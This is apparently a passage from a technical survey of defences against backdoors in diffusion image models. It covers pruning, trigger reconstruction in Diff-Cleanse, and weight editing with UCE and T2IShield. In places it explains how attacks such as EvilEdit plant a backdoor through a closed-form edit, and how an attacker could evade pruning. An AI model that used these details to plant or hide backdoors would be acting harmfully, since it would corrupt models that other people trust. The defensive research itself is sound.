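$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

The adjustment protects clean quality, but it can also restore a backdoor. Suppose the two weights in the example partly substitute for each other on clean images, so that $H$ has a 1 in its off-diagonal entries. Deleting $w_1$ alone still raises the clean loss by 2. Then raising $w_2$ from 0 to 1 reduces that increase to 1.5, but it also returns the backdoor strength $w_1+w_2$ to its original value of 1. A repair that compensates for lost quality therefore has to account for the backdoor as well.

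Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBS-Diff*, applied the 1992 method to large text-to-image models without backdoors. They removed 15% of the attention heads and feed-forward neurons from most layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large. Choosing them by the size of their weights raised FID from 32 to 159, while choosing them by curvature and adjusting the remaining weights raised it only to 33. Both pruned models were the same size, so the difference came from which parts were removed and how the rest were adjusted. Even the better model lost some quality, because its score on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, fell from 0.75 to 0.64 although its FID barely changed.

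### Where the approximation fails

Lam, Das and Le (2026), in *Importance-Aware OBS Pruning for Diffusion Models*, point out that diffusion models rarely satisfy the assumption that the slope is zero, since one network trains on many noise levels and the slope is not zero for any particular batch or timestep. Some pruning methods use the slope to score each weight's importance.

In a backdoored model, the clean loss can also have a slope because the attacker minimised a combination of clean loss and backdoor loss. Training tends to stop where the slopes of the two losses cancel, even if neither is zero. A small change to the weights that weakens the backdoor can then lower the clean loss. This may partly explain why some repaired models in An and colleagues' experiments had a better FID than before the repair.

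A defender also has to estimate the curvature from data. Zhu and colleagues compute it for each layer from the inputs that the layer receives while the model generates sample images. If the samples never produce some kind of input, the estimated curvature in that direction is zero, and damaging changes there appear harmless. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, image quality improved sharply as they used more prompts, up to about 100, and then levelled off. So few prompts were needed partly because each one supplies data from many image locations and timesteps. But they measured average quality on 1,000 everyday captions, which would show little about subjects missing from the 100 prompts. Lam and colleagues deliberately use this dependence on the prompts. For example, they make a pruned model better at drawing cats by calibrating it on prompts that mention cats.

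Large changes cause a different problem, because the curvature of the loss at the original weights may not hold further away. The effects of separate changes also no longer sum to their combined effect. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* notes that pruning several filters affects the loss nonlinearly, so scores for single filters cannot predict the result.

Wan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning for Sparse Diffusion Models Based on Gradient Flow*, compared removing nearly half of a model's parameters at once with removing them gradually, using the same total amount of training for both. When the smallest weights were removed first, gradual pruning gave an FID of 5.38 on CIFAR-10, against 5.48 for pruning at once, and 6.81 against 7.08 on celebrity faces. These gains are small, but long fine-tuning had already repaired much of the damage. On a model of bedrooms, pruning the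 smallest weights at once raised the FID from 6.9 to 63.9, even after 200,000 training steps.

Backdoor repairs usually change far less than half of a network, which keeps them closer to the region where the approximation works. However, the approximation describes the training loss, the average error of single noise predictions. Generating an image takes many predictions in sequence, so the same rise in loss can damage images by very different amounts.

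### Errors carry over from one timestep to the next

A change to the weights slightly alters the network's prediction at every timestep, and each step starts from the image that the previous one left. Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, worked out how these errors combine in DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way. One DDIM step has the form

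$$x_{t-1} = A_t\,x_t + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are constants from the noise schedule. Let $e_t$ be the error in the network's prediction and $d_t$ the error that the image has already accumulated. Then

$$d_{t-1} \approx (A_t + B_tJ_t)\,d_t + B_t\,e_t$$

The matrix $J_t$ describes how the prediction changes when the input changes. The first term is the error carried over from earlier steps, multiplied by a factor that may enlarge or shrink it. The last term is the new error from this step. If every step enlarged errors by 2%, an error from the first of 50 steps would be about 2.6 times as large by the end.

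Zhong and colleagues measured the largest factor by which each step could enlarge an error in a CIFAR-10 model, averaged over 100 generated images. It was above 1 at every step, and they conclude that errors tend to grow exponentially. The measurement supports only the weaker claim that an error can grow at each step, since an error that points in another direction may shrink. They studied models that use low-precision weights or reuse earlier computations, not models repaired to remove a backdoor. The recursion still applies to a repaired model, since it only requires that the predictions have changed. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) used a different derivation, with simplifying assumptions about the network's output, and similarly concluded that a denoising step passes on at least all of the error it receives.

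If errors accumulate, the early steps should need the most protection. Zhu and colleagues tested this by counting early steps more heavily when estimating curvature, then setting half of the weights in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to zero. The ImageReward score was 0.644, compared with 0.636 when all steps counted equally and 0.617 when later steps counted more. This ranking fits the theory, but the differences are small.

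### Early steps set the layout, later ones the detail

The kind of damage also depends on the timestep. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.4. These are networks that split an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as a book or a cartoon style. Tinaz and colleagues then strengthened chosen features at different stages of generation:

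- Early on, they could move an object to a chosen quarter of the picture, but attempts to change the style rearranged the scene instead.
- In the middle, they could no longer move objects, but they could turn the picture into a cartoon.
- Near the end, they could change only fine texture.

Activations in the first step were enough to predict roughly where objects would end up in the image, even though the network's output still looked like noise.

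Newer models also settle the layout early. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, estimated the finished image at each step and scored how well it matched the prompt. The score rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the generation process in Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main layout.

An error in the early steps can misplace an object or leave it out, and the later steps will add convincing detail to the wrong scene. Clean FID can miss these errors. An error confined to the late steps would spoil the texture but leave the scene intact.

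The network uses the same weights at every timestep, so a repair aimed at some timesteps also affects the others. This includes fine-tuning repairs that train only within a window of timesteps where the backdoor acts.

### Every prompt passes through the same matrices

In a text-to-image model, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in each cross-attention layer process every word of every prompt. Suppose a defender wants to move the output for a trigger word, whose encoding is $c$, by an amount $s$. The simplest change to the matrix that achieves this is

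$$\Delta W = \frac{s\,c^{T}}{\|c\|^2}$$

For any other word, with encoding $p$, the output then moves by

$$\Delta W\,p = \frac{c^{T}p}{\|c\|^2}\,s$$

A word whose encoding has an overlap of 0.3 with $c$ moves by 30% of the intended shift, and a word whose encoding is at right angles to $c$ does not move. Related words have overlapping encodings, so an edit to "car" also affects "truck".

Editing methods can include a list of words to preserve, but this does not always protect those words. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, studied Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which computes the new matrix with a single formula that balances changing the target against preserving other words. They proved that if a preserved word has overlap $\lambda$ with the target, measured relative to all the words in the calculation, its output moves at least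 $\lambda$ times as far as the target's.

One experiment erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used a classifier to check whether the model could still draw the other nine. With UCE, accuracy on those nine fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points, from 85.9%. The drop depended heavily on which object was erased. Erasing "cassette player" lowered accuracy on the other classes by 20.8 points, while erasing "English springer", a dog breed, did not lower it at all. An alternative edit, which leaves the encodings of the preserved words unchanged, reduced the average loss to 2.4 points. Some loss remained because the text encoder adds information about a word's position and mixes in its neighbours, so the same word is encoded differently in each prompt.

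Tests with closely related concepts show greater damage. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated images from 5,056 prompts such as "a small red wooden car". Accuracy on the concepts that each method should have preserved fell from about 92% to between 53 and 68%, and it fell most for concepts close to the erased one. Erasing "red car", for instance, affected "red bus". UCE preserved other concepts best of the six, but its accuracy still fell by about 25 points, far more than in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompts, and the nine unrelated objects in Zhang and colleagues' test are easier to preserve than concepts close to the erased one.

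These experiments erase ordinary concepts, whereas a trigger is often a rarer phrase or character with fewer closely related terms. Removing a trigger can still damage ordinary images. When *Backdoor Sentinel* used UCE to remove a BadT2I backdoor with a single-token trigger, clean FID rose from 39 to 129. The paper attributes the damage to the difficulty of editing a token that has no clear meaning.

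### When the attacker has overwritten a concept

Removing the link between a trigger and its target does not necessarily restore what the model produced for the same input before the backdoor was added. With a noise trigger, the model still responds correctly to clean noise, and with an extra character as the trigger, it still responds correctly to the prompt without that character. A defender can use these correct responses as a guide.

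The problem arises when the attacker uses meaningful words as the trigger and replaces their meaning. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s test, EvilEdit had replaced the model's output for "beautiful dog" with its output for "zebra". UCE then redirected the phrase to the output for an empty prompt, which removed the zebra without restoring the dog. ASR fell from 47% to under 1%, but trigger FID, measured against images from a clean model, only fell from 134 to 116, so triggered prompts still gave images far from normal. Clean FID rose from 36 to 112, so the edit also badly damaged images from prompts without the trigger.

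To restore the concept, a defender needs information from somewhere else. This could be an untouched copy of the original model, correctly captioned images or the model's output for a related phrase that the attacker left alone, such as "dog". An untouched copy may not exist if the attacker trained the model from scratch, and if it does exist, it may lack what the model learned later. A related phrase only approximates the lost meaning.

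## Pruning the channels that carry the backdoor

If a defender could find the channels behind a noise trigger and delete only those, the model could go back to making normal images without any outside information. In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang and colleagues attempt this by reconstructing a trigger, using it to find the channels, deleting them and fine-tuning the rest of the network. The idea of deleting units to disable a backdoor comes from work on classifiers, where the procedure is simpler.

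### Why the classifier method does not transfer directly

*Fine-Pruning* deletes the least active neurons in a classifier's last convolutional layer until accuracy on clean inputs falls by more than a set amount. With a limit of 4%, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0 in a face recognition model, from 77% to 13% in a speech recognition model and from 98% to 35% in a traffic sign detector. An attacker who expects pruning can concentrate the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use, so the full defence adds a short round of training on clean data.

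Several parts of this recipe don't transfer well to diffusion models. A defender can quickly check a classifier's accuracy after each deletion, but measuring FID requires generating thousands of images. A classifier's last convolutional layer also holds a condensed description of the input that determines the label, whereas the last layers of a U-Net produce a full-resolution noise prediction, and the backdoor may be anywhere in the network. When Jiang and colleagues pruned only the deep layers, the share they had to delete varied widely between attacks.

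Ranking neurons by their activity on clean data also ignores the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests fine-pruning on a backdoored model that generates small molecules. Deleting the 10% of neurons least active on clean data left the ASR at 95%. Deleting 20% lowered it to 67%, and 97% of the molecules generated without the trigger were still chemically valid. Lowering the ASR further greatly reduced the quality of the molecules generated without the trigger.

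Adversarial Neuron Pruning, another classifier defence, changes the weights slightly and deletes the neurons most sensitive to the change. It is based on the idea that a backdoored classifier predicts the attacker's class when its weights shift in certain ways. Chou and colleagues changed the weights of BadDiffusion models in this way only to detect the backdoor, by checking whether the altered model produced the attacker's target. They did not delete any neurons, so their paper does not show whether pruning removes a BadDiffusion backdoor.

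Even as a detector, the method was unstable. Disturbances proportional to each weight made the gradients explode, so Chou and colleagues switched to absolute ones. On a model with 5% poisoned data, the error between the reconstructed target and the real one fell to 0.030 after three epochs, then rose to 0.106 by the fifth, when the reconstruction had become a black image. Doubling the learning rate made the error grow from the start.

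Other studies have gone on to delete the channels. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) tests this on a backdoored diffusion model that protects a classifier, with a defender who has the whole clean dataset. When the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 20%, clean accuracy had already dropped below 25%. A higher learning rate brought the ASR close to zero and clean accuracy to about 10%. The paper attributes this to the entanglement of the triggered and normal denoising processes. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), the same defence had no effect on a hidden trigger.

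Classifier research still relies on the idea that particular channels cause the backdoor. For example, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applies a mask to the channels of each convolutional layer. It assumes that the defender has a few correctly labelled clean images, but an unconditional diffusion model has no labels.

### Reconstructing a trigger from look-alike images

Triggered noise makes a backdoored model produce nearly identical images, or at least images of one class. Jiang and colleagues therefore search for any pattern that makes the model's outputs alike. They start from a random pattern $r^s$, add it to a batch of $N$ noise samples, generate the images and convert each one to a vector $Z_i$ with CLIP's image encoder. The search lowers

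$$\ell_s = 1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\left(Z_i,Z_j\right)$$

which reaches zero when all the images are the same.

Clean models also have patterns that reduce variety, but these usually lead to a flat colour or to random noise. A second term therefore penalises images whose entropy $H_i$, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, is too high or too low for a recognisable picture:

$$\ell_e=\sum_i\left[\max(H_i-8.5,\,0)+\max(0.1-H_i,\,0)\right]$$

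An optimiser adjusts $r^s$ to lower a weighted sum of the two terms, for at most 100 rounds. It stops early if more than half of the batch forms a single cluster of look-alikes, which Jiang and colleagues take as the sign of a backdoor. Without the entropy term, detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%, depending on the attack.

The reconstructed patterns do not look like the attacker's triggers, but they set off the backdoor in 71 to 100% of samples, depending on the type of model. On VillanDiffusion models, they set off the backdoor far more often than triggers reconstructed with Elijah's method.

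### Scoring each channel

The next step is to estimate how much each channel matters to triggered noise and how much to clean noise. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the weight times the gradient of the loss. Diff-Cleanse adds these products over all the weights $\theta_{ik}$ of channel $i$:

$$I(\theta_i, X)=\sum_k\left|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>950}\frac{\partial L_t(\theta,X)}{\partial\theta_{ik}}\right|,\qquad L_t=\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

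This is cheaper than the curvature methods, because it needs only gradients. The defender computes the score on clean inputs $x_t^c$, made in the usual way from clean images and noise, and again on inputs that carry the reconstructed trigger:

$$x_t^b=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+\rho_t\,r^s$$

The defender does not know how the attacker mixed in the trigger, so $\rho_t$ is a guess that rises linearly from almost 0 to 1. The loss on triggered inputs still uses the plain noise $\epsilon$ as its target. A backdoored model predicts the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, so its error is large, and the gradients indicate which weights are responsible.

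The sum covers only timesteps above 950, the first 50 of the 1,000 generation steps. The triggered loss is largest there, and the short window saves computation. But a clean score from this window is a poor measure of how much ordinary images need a channel later, for fine detail, so the defender could delete useful channels. However, Jiang and colleagues tried other thresholds on three models and found that the backdoor always disappeared and the choice of threshold made little difference.

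The defender subtracts the clean score from the triggered score and deletes the channels with the largest difference in each layer. Take three channels with two weights each, and gradients already summed over the timesteps:

| Channel | Weights | Clean gradients | Triggered gradients | Clean score | Triggered score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.4 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.60, −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
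| B | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.50, −0.40 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

For channel A, the clean score is $|0.5\times0.10|+|-0.4\times0.05|=0.07$. Diff-Cleanse deletes A because it matters a lot for triggered noise and little for clean noise. A rule based on the triggered score alone would delete B and damage ordinary images. Diff-Pruning, which deletes the channels that contribute least to clean images, would delete C first and leave the backdoor intact.

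Subtraction can lead to the removal of channels that ordinary images depend on heavily. For example, a channel with a triggered score of 2.0 and a clean score of 1.5 has a difference of 0.5, so Diff-Cleanse would delete it before channel A.

### Deleting the channels and fine-tuning the rest

Deleting a channel removes its filter and the part of every later filter that reads its output, so the network becomes slightly narrower. Fine-tuning then adapts the smaller network $\theta'$ with the loss

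$$\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)\right\|^2+\left\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second pulls the pruned model's predictions towards those of the unpruned model $\theta$. Although $\theta$ still has the backdoor, it behaves normally on clean inputs, and fine-tuning uses only those. Its predictions are also an easier target than $\epsilon$, a random draw that no network can predict exactly. This helps when data are scarce.

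Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for 40 epochs on images generated by the suspect model, using 6,000 for most models and 3,000 for the 256-pixel faces. They repeated the repair with real training images on two models and saw no significant difference. On one GPU, repairing a CIFAR-10 model took 2 to 8 minutes for trigger inversion, about a minute for scoring and deletion, and about 40 minutes for fine-tuning. Training such a model took 18 to 51 hours.

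### How much backdoor goes and what it costs

The table gives the full results of Jiang and colleagues' comparison with Diff-Pruning, averaged for each type of model, with FID in absolute points. The change in ASR is the same for both methods by design, because each deleted just enough channels to eliminate the backdoor.

| Attack | Model | Change in ASR, both methods | FID rise, Diff-Pruning | FID rise, Diff-Cleanse |
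|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | 8.37 | 3.50 |
| BadDiffusion | CelebA-HQ faces | −1.00 | 8.03 | 3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, fast samplers | −0.96 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| VillanDiffusion | CelebA-HQ, fast samplers | −0.93 | 6.82 | 3.99 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, score-based model | −0.94 | 7.89 | 3.62 |
| VillanDiffusion | CelebA-HQ, latent model | −0.96 | 6.45 | 3.83 |
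| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −1.00 | 6.44 | 4.05 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −0.91 | 8.49 | 2.84 |
| TrojDiff | CelebA faces, DDPM sampler | −0.89 | 5.51 | 3.16 |
| TrojDiff | CelebA faces, DDIM sampler | −0.78 | 7.02 | 3.95 |

Diff-Pruning had to delete 13% of the channels in each layer of the CIFAR-10 models, 7% in most of the face models and 5% in the latent model. Diff-Cleanse needed to delete only 1 to 2% in all of them, a range narrow enough that a defender could simply delete 2%.

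The rise in FID is not proportional to the number of channels removed. Diff-Pruning removed several times as many channels for about twice the average rise in FID, 6.9 points against 3.5. It can reduce quality much less when used only for compression. Wan and colleagues report that it removed 44% of the parameters of a clean CIFAR-10 model and raised FID from 4.19 to 5.29, after 100,000 steps of further training. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models for fewer than 2,000 steps, on images the models had generated themselves. Much of the 3.5-point rise may therefore come from the short fine-tuning on generated images, in which case a defender with more data and computing time would lose less quality. The published comparisons do not include a run with fine-tuning and no pruning, which would settle this.

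Jiang and colleagues tested the matching term on a subset of the models by fine-tuning after the same pruning, once with the ordinary loss alone and once with both terms. Adding the matching term cut the FID rise by 0.73 to 2.44 points, or 28 to 44%, and the change in ASR stayed the same. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, the rise fell from 5.81 to 3.96. Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether they also fine-tuned the Diff-Pruning models with the matching term. If they did not, part of Diff-Cleanse's advantage comes from the loss and not from the choice of channels.

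The Diff-Cleanse paper does not give the starting FID, which is needed to judge a rise of 3 to 4 points. Chou and colleagues report FIDs for the same kinds of BadDiffusion models, also computed from 10,000 generated images. Their backdoored CelebA-HQ models scored 7.25 to 7.51, against 8.43 for the clean model they started from. Adding 3.14 points would give about 10.5, an increase of more than 40% and about two points worse than the clean model. Diff-Pruning's 8.03-point rise would more than double the FID.

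How much a rise of 3.50 in FID matters on CIFAR-10 depends on how the attacker trained the model. With 10% poisoned data, Chou and colleagues' backdoored models scored between 7.4 and 11.0, so the rise would be 32 to 47%. The clean model they had downloaded scored 14.83, worse than most of their backdoored versions, so a repaired model could still score better than the clean one. With 90% poisoned data and a grey square as the trigger, the backdoored models scored between 12 and 55, and the same rise could go unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues' averages pool models with 10 to 90% poisoned data, so they do not show how the repair affects models with good image quality, which people would most want to save.

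### Why scattered pruning lets the backdoor return

Unstructured pruning sets chosen weights to zero without changing the network's shape. Jiang and colleagues found that it often failed to eliminate the backdoor, which tended to re-emerge during fine-tuning, and that deleting whole channels largely prevented this. The only case they illustrate is the model that began to show the backdoor's target in ordinary images.

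They do not trace the cause, but a simple calculation suggests one. Suppose a channel multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so that it contributes $abx$ to the output. Setting $a$ to zero makes this contribution zero. But the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$ is proportional to $bx$, and $b$ has not been removed, so fine-tuning can increase $a$ again. If clean images made any use of the channel, the clean loss pushes $a$ back towards its old value, as does a loss term that trains the model to match the unpruned one. The response to the trigger then returns too, even though the fine-tuning data contain no triggers.

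Deleting the channel removes $a$ and $b$ together. The remaining channels would have to relearn the triggered response, and fine-tuning on clean data does not train them to do so. A defender who prunes scattered weights instead could hold them at zero during fine-tuning, but the other weights in the channel can still adapt and restore its old function.

Fine-tuning can also revive backdoors in pruned classifiers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reconstructs how a trigger changes the network's internal activations to decide what to prune. Pruning alone left an ASR of 70% for one attack on CIFAR-10 and 56% for another on traffic signs. Fine-tuning afterwards preserved accuracy but often brought the backdoor back, in one case to an ASR of 100%. The results for Diff-Cleanse cover 40 epochs of fine-tuning on a small set of images,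 so they don't cover a user who continues to train the repaired model on other images.

### Weak triggers and attackers who adapt

Diff-Cleanse does not need to reconstruct the trigger accurately. Jiang and colleagues pruned models using reconstructed triggers of varying strength, then tested them with the real trigger. The attack success rate was close to zero after pruning, even when the reconstructed trigger had rarely produced the target.

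A weak trigger can be enough because the scores only have to put the channels in the right order. A trigger must steer the whole generation process to produce the target, but it only has to raise a channel's score in the first few steps to expose that channel. In the three-channel example, if a weak trigger shrank every difference to 40% of its value, the differences would be 0.17, 0.10 and 0.004, and A would still come first. Jiang and colleagues also found that many different patterns can activate a single backdoor, so a reconstruction can look nothing like the real trigger and still activate the same channels. A reconstruction that activated none of those channels would lead the defender to delete the wrong ones.

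An attacker who knows the method could try to make triggered and clean noise look alike inside the network. Jiang and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training loss,

$$L'=L+\lambda\left\|\Delta a_t\right\|^2$$

where $\Delta a_t$ is the difference between the model's responses to clean and triggered inputs at the same timestep. They tested one trigger and target on CIFAR-10. With $\lambda=0.1$, image quality kept getting worse during training and the attack failed. With $\lambda=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the backdoor took hold, but Diff-Cleanse detected it and removed it completely. FID rose by 3.78 and 2.95 points, against 2.24 with no penalty, so hiding the backdoor may have made the repair somewhat more expensive. With one model per setting, the difference could also be chance.

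This is a mild test because the penalty works directly against the attack. The appendix defines $\Delta a_t$ in terms of the model's outputs, and a noise backdoor works only if those outputs differ. An attacker could instead align only the hidden activations, or force both behaviours into the same channels, as the pruning-aware attack in *Fine-Pruning* does. Pruning would then damage image quality however well the defender ranks the channels.

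### Pruning a text-to-image model

Jiang and colleagues worked only on unconditional models. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests pruning on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a whole scene, so any wording of "a cat chases a butterfly in the garden" can set it off. The attacker plants the backdoor by optimising the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The defence follows the approach of *Fine-Pruning* and uses no knowledge of the trigger. FID and CLIP score are measured on clean prompts.

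| Share pruned | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |
| 10% | 98% | 27.06 | 24.49 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.46 | 20.58 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.48 | 16.42 |

Pruning the first 10% of channels raises FID by more than three points and removes almost none of the backdoor. By the time the backdoor is gone, FID has doubled and the images no longer match their prompts well. FID improves between 50% and 70%, so the damage does not grow steadily with the share pruned. Deleting 90% of all the channels in Stable Diffusion would probably destroy its images, so an FID of 64 at that level suggests that the test pruned only part of the network.

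The result shows that pruning by clean activity fails against this attack, but not whether a method guided by a reconstructed trigger would do better. Such a method would need to reconstruct triggers defined by words or by meaning, and to cover the text encoder as well as the U-Net, because attacks such as Rickrolling change only the encoder.

Backdoors in $W_K$ and $W_V$ pose a further difficulty for pruning, because deleting a row to weaken the trigger also removes part of what the model computes for every other word. A defender can instead keep every row and edit the values, to try to change the output for the trigger while preserving the output for other words.

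## Editing what a trigger word means to the model

The cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ determine what each word of a prompt contributes to the picture. Model editing rewrites these matrices, or one in the text encoder, so that the trigger gives the same result as some harmless text. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds the trigger in a suspicious prompt, chooses a harmless meaning for it and rewrites the weights. For the last step, it tests UCE and REFACT, which other researchers had designed to remove artists' styles from a model or to update its facts.

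### Finding the trigger

The search starts from a prompt that a detector has flagged. The defender generates an image from the whole prompt, cuts the prompt in half and generates another image from the first half. If the two images are similar enough, the trigger must be in the first half, and the defender cuts that half again. Otherwise the defender tries the second half. If neither half reproduces the image, the defender treats the alarm as false. Similarity is the cosine between the images' CLIP vectors, with a threshold of 0.85.

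Suppose the trigger is "latte" and the prompt is "a cup of latte on a wooden table". The first half of the prompt, "a cup of latte", still produces the attacker's picture. When that phrase is split in half, only "of latte" produces it, and after one more split, only "latte" does. Finding the trigger in an eight-word prompt this way takes three rounds of splitting and at most six extra images.

Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts and reported an F1 score of 86.4%. F1 combines the share of reported triggers that are correct with the share of real triggers that the search finds. One search took about 39 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 14 seconds to generate an image.

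The search works only if the trigger still activates the backdoor after the rest of the prompt is removed. Splitting the trigger "beautiful dog" puts its two words in different halves of the prompt, and the backdoor may not activate for either half. Wang and colleagues set the trigger length to one token and tested only Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, whose targets replace the whole image. If the attacker's target is a single object within a normal scene, the rest of the scene changes as words are removed, so image similarity should be less reliable for finding the trigger.

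### Choosing a harmless meaning

Wang and colleagues aligned the trigger with the empty prompt. This suits an invisible character, which should add nothing to a picture, but not "coffee" or "beautiful dog", because users who type those words want to see coffee or a dog.

The editing methods can give a word or phrase the meaning of any other text. For example, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UCE, gave an artist's name the meaning of "art". A defender could likewise give "beautiful dog" the meaning of "dog", if the attacker has not tampered with "dog". The tests of UCE on backdoors used the empty prompt as the new meaning, so they do not show how well a closer substitute would work.

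### The formula for the cross-attention matrices

UCE treats the repair as a least-squares problem. Let $c$ be the trigger's encoding, $W_{\text{old}}$ the current matrix and $v^*$ the output that the trigger should have, which is $W_{\text{old}}$ times the encoding of the empty prompt. Let $P$ be a list of encodings to protect. The new matrix $W$ should send $c$ to $v^*$ and leave the outputs for $P$ where they were:

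$$\min_W\ \left\|Wc-v^*\right\|^2+\sum_{p\in P}\left\|Wp-W_{\text{old}}\,p\right\|^2$$

This is a quadratic function of $W$, so its derivative is linear. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $W$ gives

$$W=\left(v^*c^T+\sum_{p\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,pp^T\right)\left(cc^T+\sum_{p\in P}pp^T\right)^{-1}$$

The defender applies the formula to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. The edit needs no images or training, and took about five seconds in Wang and colleagues' test. To erase several triggers at once, the defender adds a $v^*c^T$ term and a $cc^T$ term for each trigger. For a phrase of several tokens, UCE aligns the last token of the phrase with the last token of the new text.

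It is easier to see what happens to other words if $A$ stands for the matrix that the formula inverts. The solution then becomes

$$W=W_{\text{old}}+\left(v^*-W_{\text{old}}\,c\right)c^TA^{-1}$$

The output for any other encoding $p$ therefore shifts by the vector $v^*-W_{\text{old}}\,c$ multiplied by the number $c^TA^{-1}p$. The vector points from the trigger's old output towards its new one, and the number determines how far the output shifts along it. Protecting a word adds its encoding to $A$, which pushes this number towards zero for that word.

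The inverse exists only if the encodings in $A$ span the whole space. Each encoding in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 numbers, so a trigger and a short list of protected words are too few to span it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a protection term for each of the 768 coordinate directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE to produce sparse matrices, describes this as a regularisation term that penalises any change to the old matrix and guarantees that the inverse exists.

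### A two-dimensional example

Suppose encodings have only two numbers, the old matrix is the identity and the trigger is $(1,0)$. The repair should send the trigger to zero. Regularisation is unnecessary here, because the trigger and one protected word already span the plane. The outcome depends on which word the defender protects:

| Protected | Edited matrix (rows) | Trigger $(1,0)$ becomes | $(0,1)$ becomes | $(0.6,0.8)$ becomes |
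|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0.8)$ |
| $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0,0.75)$, $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0.75,1)$ | $(0.6,0.8)$ |
| Both | $(0.18,0.24)$, $(0,1)$ | $(0.18,0)$ | $(0.24,1)$ | $(0.30,0.8)$ |

If the defender protects $(0,1)$, the prompt $(0.6,0.8)$ loses the part it shares with the trigger. If the defender protects $(0.6,0.8)$ instead, $(0,1)$ changes even though it has nothing in common with the trigger. This happens because $(0,1)$ equals $(0.6,0.8)$ minus $0.6$ times the trigger, all divided by $0.8$. Since a matrix acts linearly, one that sends the trigger to zero and leaves $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged must send $(0,1)$ to $(0.6,0.8)/0.8$, which is $(0.75,1)$.

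Protecting both words does not solve the problem, because they span the plane and preserving them exactly would also preserve the trigger's output. The formula's compromise leaves 18% of the trigger's output in place and still shifts the outputs of both words. Regularisation has a similar effect because it weakly protects every direction, including the trigger's. With no protected words and a regularisation weight of 0.1, the trigger keeps about 9% of its original output.

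With 768 dimensions there is more room, but the model also has to represent many more words. Gandikota and colleagues found that when they erased ten artists' styles, other artists' styles stayed nearly unchanged only if they also protected at least 500 of those other styles. Erasing 100 styles while protecting 900 raised FID only slightly, from 14.49 to 15.09, though the images still changed, with an LPIPS of 0.30 between the original and edited models. Erasing 500 styles and protecting the other 500 raised FID to 72.40.

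*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that a later method, LocoEdit, changes only the layers and heads most responsible for a concept, and that closed-form edits still differ in how well they isolate their targets from unrelated features.

### The same edit can plant a backdoor

The formula doesn't require the new meaning to be harmless. An attacker can take "beautiful dog" as $c$ and the model's output for "zebra" as $v^*$, and the edited model will draw zebras for that phrase. EvilEdit plants its backdoors with this kind of edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$.

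The backdoor therefore changes only a few matrices. If someone has planted an EvilEdit backdoor in an otherwise unmodified copy of a public model, the defender can copy the original matrices back instead of computing an edit. If the attacker or a later user has also fine-tuned the model, this would also undo any fine-tuning of those matrices, so the defender has to edit them without knowing what the trigger phrase originally produced.

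### REFACT edits the text encoder

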